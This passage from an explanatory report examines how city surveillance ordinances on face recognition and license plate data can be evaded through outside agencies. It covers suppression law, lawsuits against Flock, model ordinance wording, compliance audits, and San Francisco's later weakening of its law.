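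Discipline depends on the police department's willingness to find fault. The New Orleans police, for example, dismissed the complaints about photos sent to Project NOLA. Under Boston's ordinance, violations "shall result in consequences," but the department would normally decide first whether a violation had occurred, and a union contract may limit the penalty. In a lawsuit, a court interprets the law instead of the department.

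### Why criminal courts rarely suppress the evidence

Officers would have a strong reason to obey a ban if courts suppressed, or refused to admit, evidence obtained by violating it. But Boston's exclusion rule applies only to bodies under the city's jurisdiction, such as a licensing board. Criminal trials take place in state and federal courts, and a city council does not write their rules of evidence.

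The US Constitution does not fill this gap. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), police in Portsmouth stopped David Lee Moore for driving with a suspended license. State law called for a summons, but the officers arrested him, searched him and found crack cocaine. The Supreme Court unanimously let prosecutors use the drugs as evidence. The Fourth Amendment required only probable cause for the arrest, which the officers had, and the state's stricter rule did not change that requirement. By the same reasoning, an Austin detective does not violate the Fourth Amendment merely by breaking the city's ban.

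A state can suppress evidence when police break its own laws, as Maine does in its face recognition statute. California's voters largely gave up this option in 1982, when they amended the state constitution to bar courts from excluding relevant evidence in criminal cases. In *In re Lance W.* (1985), the California Supreme Court held that when police break the state's own search rules, judges can suppress the evidence only if the federal Constitution requires it.

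The 1982 amendment lets the legislature create exceptions by a two-thirds vote of each house. Legislators created one in 2015 for certain electronic information, such as emails that police obtain without the required warrant, but they did not include one in SB 34, the law on sharing plate data. San Francisco's supervisors cannot create exceptions, so even a clear violation of the city's ban would not by itself keep a face recognition match out of a criminal trial.

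Even where a court could suppress the match, the trial might change very little, because prosecutors seldom show the match to a jury. They rely on evidence the police gathered afterwards, such as a witness's identification or a stolen phone in the suspect's home. The defense would have to connect that evidence to the search that produced the match, and prosecutors could reply that the police would have found the suspect anyway.

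A defendant is in a much better position if the search violated the Fourth Amendment, because the local ordinance then no longer matters. Courts disagree about whether searching license plate data violates it. In the fall of 2026, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that an officer had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching a nationwide plate database without a warrant (Gougherty, 2026, *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows*). The judge threw out the evidence, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling (Constantin, 2026, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*).

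Other judges have disagreed. In January 2026 a federal judge dismissed a challenge to 176 Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, because the network was not extensive enough to be unconstitutional, according to The Record. In October a California judge dismissed a suit against San Jose that relied on the state constitution, following an earlier decision that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). EFF, which represents the plaintiffs, plans to appeal. Its lawyers Nishar and Crocker (2026) argue in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that the judge ignored the importance of Supreme Court decisions on tracking people over time, including one from earlier in 2026.

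If higher courts adopt the Oklahoma judge's view, the rule would bind city police, state troopers and federal agents, so none of them could avoid it by asking another agency to search. It would help less against an ordinary face search, which does not trace anyone's movements. Project NOLA can retrieve 30 days of video of one person, which looks more like the plate cases.

### The silver platter doctrine

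Courts have closed a similar gap before. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court barred federal prosecutors from using evidence that federal officers had seized unlawfully, but let them use evidence that local police had seized in the same way. Federal agents could therefore benefit from searches that the Constitution forbade them to make. In *Lustig v. United States* (1949), Justice Felix Frankfurter described such evidence as turned over "on a silver platter" if no federal officer took part in the search.

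*Elkins v. United States* (1960) ended the practice by a vote of five to four. Oregon officers had seized recordings and recording equipment from a home, and two state courts found the search unlawful. Federal agents then obtained the material and used it in a wiretapping prosecution. The Supreme Court held that federal courts could not admit evidence from a search by state officers if the same search by federal officers would have violated the Fourth Amendment.

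The old rule resembles Boston's request clause because it allowed outside evidence if the officers who received it had not helped obtain it. *Elkins* replaced it with a test closer to Austin's ban on "information obtained" from face recognition, which applies no matter who requested the information. The history supports Austin's stricter wording. While courts accepted the evidence, federal agents had a reason to welcome unlawful state searches, and defendants had to prove cooperation that federal and state officers could hide.

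The comparison is flawed because the Oregon officers had themselves violated the Constitution. By 1960 the Court had already held that the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches applied to state police. But the fusion center NCRIC breaks no law when it runs a face search for San Francisco. A court that excluded the match would be punishing the recipient's breach of a local rule, which is a much weaker reason to exclude evidence. The Supreme Court could also set the rules of evidence for federal trials, and no city council has that power over the courts.

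*Elkins* fits Massachusetts better, because a suburban department that sends Boston a match from a forbidden Clearview search has itself broken state law.

New Jersey's highest court dealt with a closer parallel to San Francisco in *State v. Mollica* (1989). Federal agents had obtained a hotel's phone records without a warrant. Federal law allowed this, but the state constitution would have barred New Jersey police from doing the same. The court allowed state prosecutors to use such records if the federal agents had acted independently, but not if state officers were so closely involved that the agents were in effect acting for them. Boston drew a similar distinction, but New Jersey's came from the state constitution, so the courts could enforce it by suppressing evidence.

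### Lawsuits over shared data

Most of the recent lawsuits over shared surveillance data concern license plates, partly because plaintiffs can cite search logs. On December 28, 2025, Michael Moore, a retired teacher, filed a proposed class action against San Francisco. He argued that the city's plate readers violated the Fourth Amendment and that sharing their data with agencies in other states broke California law. He asked the court to shut the cameras down and delete the data.

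Moore dropped the case on January 27, 2026, before the city had responded, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Moore v. City and County of San Francisco*. The court therefore never ruled on whether the sharing was legal. A plaintiff who withdraws this early can normally file again.

In the next suit, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on February 26, the Oakland law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) sued Flock itself for allegedly sharing Californians' movements with police in violation of state privacy law. According to KTVU, the suit cites the 1.6 million outside searches of San Francisco's data and alleges more than a million outside searches of Los Altos's. The case later moved to federal court, where ten drivers filed a *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in April.

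Other drivers have made similar claims. On June 25, Judge Vince Chhabria appointed lead lawyers for a federal case, *In re: Flock Group Inc. Automated License Plate Reader Litigation*, according to one of the firms, Bursor & Fisher (2026). The February suit may now be part of that case. Another class action had followed by early December, Richards (2026) reported in *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE*. Flock says its privacy protections comply with state law.

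SB 34 gives drivers a stronger financial remedy than either city's ordinance. Someone harmed by a violation can sue whoever knowingly caused the harm, and a court can award at least $2,500 in damages plus attorneys' fees. Across a large class of drivers, that could cost Flock far more than any single contract is worth. But the drivers must prove both harm and knowledge. A nationwide search that found nothing in San Francisco may not have harmed anyone there. The Human Rights Commission found that the police did not know nationwide lookup was on, which makes it harder to hold the police liable and may help the drivers show that Flock did know.

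Other plaintiffs want court orders rather than damages. Daylight San Diego's *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego* (2026) reports that the local ACLU and a group serving new Americans asked a state judge in October to end the city's plate reader contracts and have the cameras removed. California's attorney general sued El Cajon in October 2025, seeking an order enforcing state law, according to his *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*. Because he sues on behalf of the state, he should not have to find a driver the sharing harmed.

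## How the wording of an ordinance opens or closes each gap

Audits and lawsuits can enforce a surveillance law only as far as its wording goes. Building a short model ordinance one clause at a time makes it easier to see which words close which gap. It starts with a bare ban:

> No city department may use face recognition.

Suppose the following things happen in a city with this law:

- A neighboring police department sends a city detective a face recognition match that nobody requested.
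- The detective emails a photo to that department and asks for a face search.
- A private camera network recognizes a wanted man and alerts a patrol officer's phone.
- A city officer whom ICE has deputized scans a driver's face with a federal app.
- A state analyst who may search the city's license plate records runs a search for a federal agent who may not.
- An ICE agent scans a pedestrian's face with a federal phone app.

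The bare ban on face recognition closes few of the gaps. An outsider runs the software for the match, the requested search and the alert, so the police can argue, as they did in New Orleans, that only the outsider "used" it. The ban probably applies to the deputized officer, who runs the app personally, but the officer can claim to have been working for ICE rather than for a city department. The ban doesn't cover the plate search, which doesn't involve face recognition. Intergovernmental immunity protects the ICE agent, and no wording in the ordinance can change that.

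### Requests and results

The first addition covers the person who asks for a search:

> No city official may ask anyone to run a face search, or give anyone an image expecting them to run one.

This clause closes the gap for the emailed photo. The word "expecting" covers bulletins like San Francisco's, which don't mention face recognition but may go to an agency that searches every photo it gets. The clause also bars an officer from giving a private network a suspect's picture to watch for, but the officer can still act on a call that the network makes unprompted.

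Some of the searches that Austin's officers obtained led to criminal charges, so this wording would lose police some leads. Officers may also hesitate to send a photo to a neighboring department when they only want people there to look at it. An exemption for any bulletin that includes an instruction not to run a face search could reassure them.

The next addition covers the result:

> No city official may obtain, keep or act on information from face recognition, no matter who ran the search. An official who receives such information by accident must log it, withhold it from investigators and tell the prosecutor.

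The police can no longer use the unrequested match or the private network's alert. But an officer who has read a name may still look for other evidence against that person. The duty to tell the prosecutor gives the defense a chance to find out.

This clause probably has the most serious drawbacks, because the police may have to set aside a correct name in a murder case. It can also worry people who own cameras. VentureBeat (2019) reported that members of Stop Crime SF sent San Francisco's supervisors more than a dozen letters asking them to change the 2019 law's rules on sharing video with police. A sentence stating that ordinary video is not "information from face recognition" would address much of that concern. An exception for unrequested matches in serious cases would reduce the drawbacks further, but the clause would then narrow the gap instead of closing it.

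### Officers on task forces

> "City official" means anyone the city employs, including while working under another government's direction.

This definition settles most of the doubt about the officer ICE has deputized, because the federal statute makes that work subject to local law. It is less certain to hold for an officer on an FBI task force, where the federal government could claim immunity. The council can reduce that risk by refusing to lend an officer unless the task force agreement lets the officer obey the ordinance. An Oakland ordinance provides a precedent by setting conditions for police cooperation with the FBI, according to CityLab (2019).

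A city may lose its place on a task force if the FBI won't accept an officer who cannot use the bureau's tools. San Diego's council avoided that risk by exempting task force officers. The Tenth Amendment Center (2022), which campaigns for limits on federal power, blamed the exemption on police pressure.

A definition also cannot cover officials whom state law protects from the council's control. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit of San Francisco's surveillance law by the city Controller's Office, counted 26 exempt tools at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's. The exemption therefore matters much more than the district attorney's one known letter from 2025 suggests. The audit gives face recognition software as an example for both offices. A San Francisco police detective may not need to go outside city government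 to have a face recognition search run, which is another reason for a rule on results from any source.

### Sharing agreements and vendor settings

> No department may share surveillance data, regularly receive it, or lend an officer to a task force without a council-approved agreement. The agreement must name every agency that gets access and forbid each one to run searches on behalf of anyone else.

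The clause narrows this gap but does not close it. The analyst who runs a plate search for a federal agent would now break a promise to the city, and the city could end the agency's access. But the city would first have to find out, and its own log would list only the analyst's agency.

An ordinance also needs to count informal arrangements as agreements. The San Francisco Administrative Code requires approval for any "oral or written agreement" under which an outsider regularly supplies surveillance data. That wording could cover an arrangement like the one in New Orleans, where the police received alerts for two years without a contract.

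Approval takes time, and the council of a city that shares plate data with hundreds of agencies can't debate each agency separately. It could approve a standard agreement and a list of agencies. The city can also lose a grant if the council votes too slowly, so a deadline helps. The Boston City Council gives itself 60 days to vote on a new tool.

> The city controls who can search its data. No vendor may turn on a sharing feature without the city's written consent.

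San Francisco's police needed a rule like this when they did not know that nationwide lookup was on. The ordinance should require every vendor's contract to include the same wording, so that the city can enforce it against the vendor. The vendor may charge more or refuse, and the department will need someone who understands the settings.

This clause does not stop the analyst, who has permission to search. A stricter version would end direct access for outsiders and require city staff to run each search after asking who wants the result. The analyst could still lie, and the work would take an enormous amount of staff time unless the city accepted far fewer searches.

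### Logs, audits and lawsuits

> The police must log every search they request from an outsider or run for one, recording the officer, the case number and the final recipient. Outside agencies must keep the same record when they search city data. An auditor from outside the police department checks these records every year.

San Francisco adopted similar rules in 2022 for live video from private cameras. According to the city, the rules required a log of each request for footage, including requests the camera's owner refused, and allowed the log to be audited on demand.

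The main cost is staff. At a hearing on the 2019 law, a San Francisco police official estimated that the policy reviews would need about two to four employees over the next year or so, according to notes by the technology industry group sf.citi. The city's technology committee received no extra money for the law and assigned one full-time employee to it. San Jose's privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-time employee.

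> Anyone may sue to enforce this ordinance, and the city pays the legal fees of a plaintiff who wins.

San Francisco Supervisor Matt Dorsey argues that paying such fees encourages "baseless but costly lawsuits," which he said had already wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars. EFF replied that the city spent roughly $70 million between 2010 and 2023 settling suits over alleged police misconduct. The comparison suggests that surveillance suits are a small part of the city's legal costs, but it doesn't show that they have merit. A better answer is that a baseless suit should lose, in which case the city pays only its own lawyers.

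Each row of the table includes all the clauses in the rows above it. "Closed" means the wording forbids the city's part in the situation, and "narrowed" means it forbids only some versions of that part or leaves real doubt about whether it is forbidden.

| Ordinance so far | Unrequested match | Requested search | Private network's alert | Officer deputized by ICE | Plate search through an intermediary | Federal agent's app |
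|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ban on "use" | Open | Open | Open | Narrowed | Open | Out of reach |
| Request clause | Open | Closed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Open | Out of reach |
| Results from any source | Closed | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Open | Out of reach |
| Definition of "official" | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open | Out of reach |
| Approval of agreements | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Out of reach |
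| Control of vendor settings | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Out of reach |
| Logs and outside audit | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Out of reach |
| Right to sue | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Narrowed | Out of reach |

The last three clauses don't change any cell in the table. Control of vendor settings blocks a different route into the data, and the other two don't prohibit any additional kind of surveillance. But without logs, audits and lawsuits, a detective could ignore the restrictions behind the closed cells with little risk.

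### Emergencies

The model has no emergency exception, and a badly written one could reopen every gap the other clauses closed. Detroit's oversight ordinance lets police continue or expand surveillance in an emergency without council approval. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of public participation in AI policy, the ordinance lets the police define what counts as an emergency and moves the approval process into closed session.

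San Francisco's exception is narrower. It applies only when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the department must stop using the tool within seven days and report to the supervisors within 60. The city's auditors found six such reports, all from the police. Two were late, one by 8 days and the other by 45. The auditors could check only the reports that departments had posted, so they would have missed any emergency use that a department did not report.

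### The ACLU's model bill

The ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), the current text of the model bill that many oversight ordinances draw on, sets up an approval process rather than a ban. The ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS) Model Bill* (2021) included a face recognition ban only as an optional addition.

The ACLU's bill is stronger than the model ordinance in several ways. A department that wants to share data must name the agencies that will receive it and explain how it will prevent them from passing the data on. The bill protects whistleblowers and makes knowing violations a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500. The city must delete data it obtained unlawfully, but must first give the defendant a copy of anything that may help the defense. Boston's deletion rule does not explicitly require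 this.

The bill also voids contract terms that conflict with it, including nondisclosure agreements, which companies use to keep police from discussing their products. An article in Lawfare found that local approval procedures showed promise but urged cities to do more about these agreements.

The bill is weaker on borrowed searches because it has no clause covering requests. It requires approval for "acquiring or borrowing" a tool and for agreements to use one, but a detective who emails a photo to a friend in another department can argue that the email is neither. A ban on agreements that exchange private surveillance data for payment or other consideration would probably miss a network like Project NOLA, which charged New Orleans nothing.

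Task force officers are also a weak point because the bill's definition of a "municipal entity" doesn't mention them. Another section helps by binding city "employees or agents" personally, but it exempts responses to any declared local, state or federal emergency, and federal emergencies can last for years. A city could use the ACLU's approval process and add the model ordinance's clauses on requests, results and task forces.

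A longer bill may be harder to pass. The Policing Project's *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act* builds on the ACLU's text but drops or simplifies some requirements so that more places will adopt it. That may be worthwhile for a city that would otherwise have no law, as long as the dropped clauses are not the ones that make departments comply.

### Whether departments comply

Most research on these ordinances examines whether departments publish what the law requires. In the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post*, Rebecca Williams compared 16 local laws in April 2021. Fifteen required annual reports, but she found 2020 reports from only five places. Ten let residents sue, and two provided for suppression of evidence. Only four covered every department without exceptions for some police tools or investigations.

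The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York advocacy group, also reviewed local ordinances in 2021. It found that transparency had improved significantly in the more successful places but thought it too early to judge many of the others. New York City did worst. Its law required the police to publish policies for their tools but not to get approval, and *Above the Law* (2021) concluded that the police had twice failed to clear "even the low bar" the law set.

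In *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, Southerland (2023) studied Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco through public records and interviews. The public learned through Seattle's ordinance that the transportation department was tracking cars and people by their devices' Wi-Fi signals. In Oakland, the police failed to audit their license plate readers or produce annual reports on them. The city's privacy commission recommended a two-year ban on the readers, and Brian Hofer, who had led the commission, sued the city for breaking its own law.

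Such commissions can only advise. In Seattle, a citizens' group asked the council to cut the storage period for license plate data from 90 days to 45, but the council kept it at 90.

There is less evidence that the laws reduce surveillance. Southerland quotes a member of the public who told Oakland's commission in 2020 that the police had used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to track phones, dozens of times in 2007 but only three times since the ordinance. The drop may be real, but police technology changed a lot in those years.

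San Francisco's audit is the most detailed check on a single city. The auditors looked at one tool from each of 12 departments. All 12 had filed their annual reports on time, but some of the reports were nearly useless. The fire department's entire account of its drones was "The technology has been used according to policy." No city body was responsible for checking whether departments obeyed the law as a whole.

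The auditors also found that the city still had no approved policy for 31 tools it had been using since before the 2019 law. Twenty-two of them belonged to the police. The ordinance let departments keep using such tools until the supervisors voted on a policy, so a department lost nothing by submitting one late. Under the ACLU's bill, a department must stop using an old tool if the council hasn't approved it within 180 days of receiving the proposal.

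Part of the backlog came from treating every tool alike. In San Francisco, a device that anonymously counts visitors to a park needs the same approval as a drone capable of face recognition. San Jose sends only high-risk uses to its council. The auditors recommended a similar system, but San Francisco's supervisors rejected the idea, saying the technology committee already considered risk in practice. San Jose's approach would leave more time for the agreements and tools that matter most, as long as the police don't decide which of their own tools are low-risk.

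Some activists think that even a well-run approval process does harm, because a department can answer any complaint by saying that the council approved the tool. Southerland accepts much of this criticism but concludes that the laws are still worth using, partly because they can lead to bans.

### Whether strict rules drive use out of sight

Opponents of a strict ban can argue that officers will keep running face searches and hide them. There is some evidence for this. A Seattle detective obtained Clearview AI independently and never sought the approval that the city's ordinance required. The detective was using it by September 2019, but this came to light only through a resident's records request in 2020. Officers in San Francisco and Austin also turned to outside agencies after their cities' bans. Opponents can argue that if the police were allowed to search openly, they would at least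 keep records.

But police in New Orleans and Miami also hid face searches when no ban applied. Allowing the searches doesn't guarantee that police will record them either, since New Orleans officers later had an approved route and still sent photos to Project NOLA.

A rule also changes what happens after someone discovers a search. In Seattle, the discovery led to an investigation and a reprimand for the detective, and advocates then won a ban covering all of King County. Without the ordinance, the detective might not have broken any rule, and the city would have had much less reason to investigate.

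Nobody can count hidden searches, so it is uncertain whether bans cause more of them than permission does. The possibility that they do is a good reason to add logs, training and whistleblower protection to a ban, but a weaker reason to permit the searches, because officers who evade a ban may also evade the paperwork that comes with permission.

### Making the rules last

A city can weaken a surveillance ordinance without repealing it by changing what happens when legislators do nothing. San Francisco did this in 2024 with Proposition E, which passed with 54% of the vote, according to Xpress Magazine, and left most of the city's surveillance law in place. Before, the police normally could not use a new tool until the supervisors approved a policy for it. Now the police have a year to submit a policy, and they can keep using the tool after that year unless the supervisors pass an ordinance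 rejecting the policy.

The measure also allowed police cameras and drones to be exempt from the whole surveillance chapter, which contains the face recognition ban. By March 2026 the police had 98 drones. The city's auditors believe the police may now use face recognition on drone video during vehicle pursuits. The opposing argument is that the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter. A council could avoid this dispute by putting its ban in a separate chapter and stating that no device exemption lifts the ban.

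In December 2024 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors made a smaller change, moving the job of writing surveillance policies from the technology committee to the departments that use the tools. In September 2025 Dorsey and two colleagues proposed ending legal-fee awards to people who successfully sue under the law, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That bill was still pending in July 2026 (Bultman, 2026, *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*).

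Another bill did pass in July 2026, by a vote of 7 to 4. Among many other changes to the city's code, the 362-page ordinance cut the audit of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Mission Local (2026) reported that the city attorney's office had worked with a Stanford University lab that used AI to find redundant rules. Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who voted no, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to understand what the bill would change. Supervisors Jackie Fielder and Shamann Walton objected to the less frequent audits. Late amendments restored other reports, such as those on sexual harassment.

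The yearly audit had not worked well, since the one published in October 2025 examined policies approved before November 2023. But a five-year cycle suits Proposition E especially badly, because the police could start using a tool just after one audit, submit a policy a year later and keep using it for almost four more years before the next audit.

A council can't stop a later council from changing an ordinance, but it can choose what happens if nobody acts. Permission for a tool could expire every two years unless the council renews it, while the ban would have no end date. San Francisco's 2022 rules on private cameras had an expiry date, and Virginia's permission for face recognition lapsed in this way in 2026. The council would have to vote again every two years, and a busy council may renew everything without much thought.

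Supporters can give the ordinance stronger protection by taking it to the voters. A California council normally can't repeal an ordinance that voters adopted unless the measure allows it. A public vote would have kept the audit rule out of a 362-page bill, but it would also make drafting mistakes harder to fix. San Francisco had to amend its face recognition ban within months because the ban covered ordinary phones. A city could therefore pass the ordinance through its council first, correct it after a year or two of use, and then put it on the ballot.
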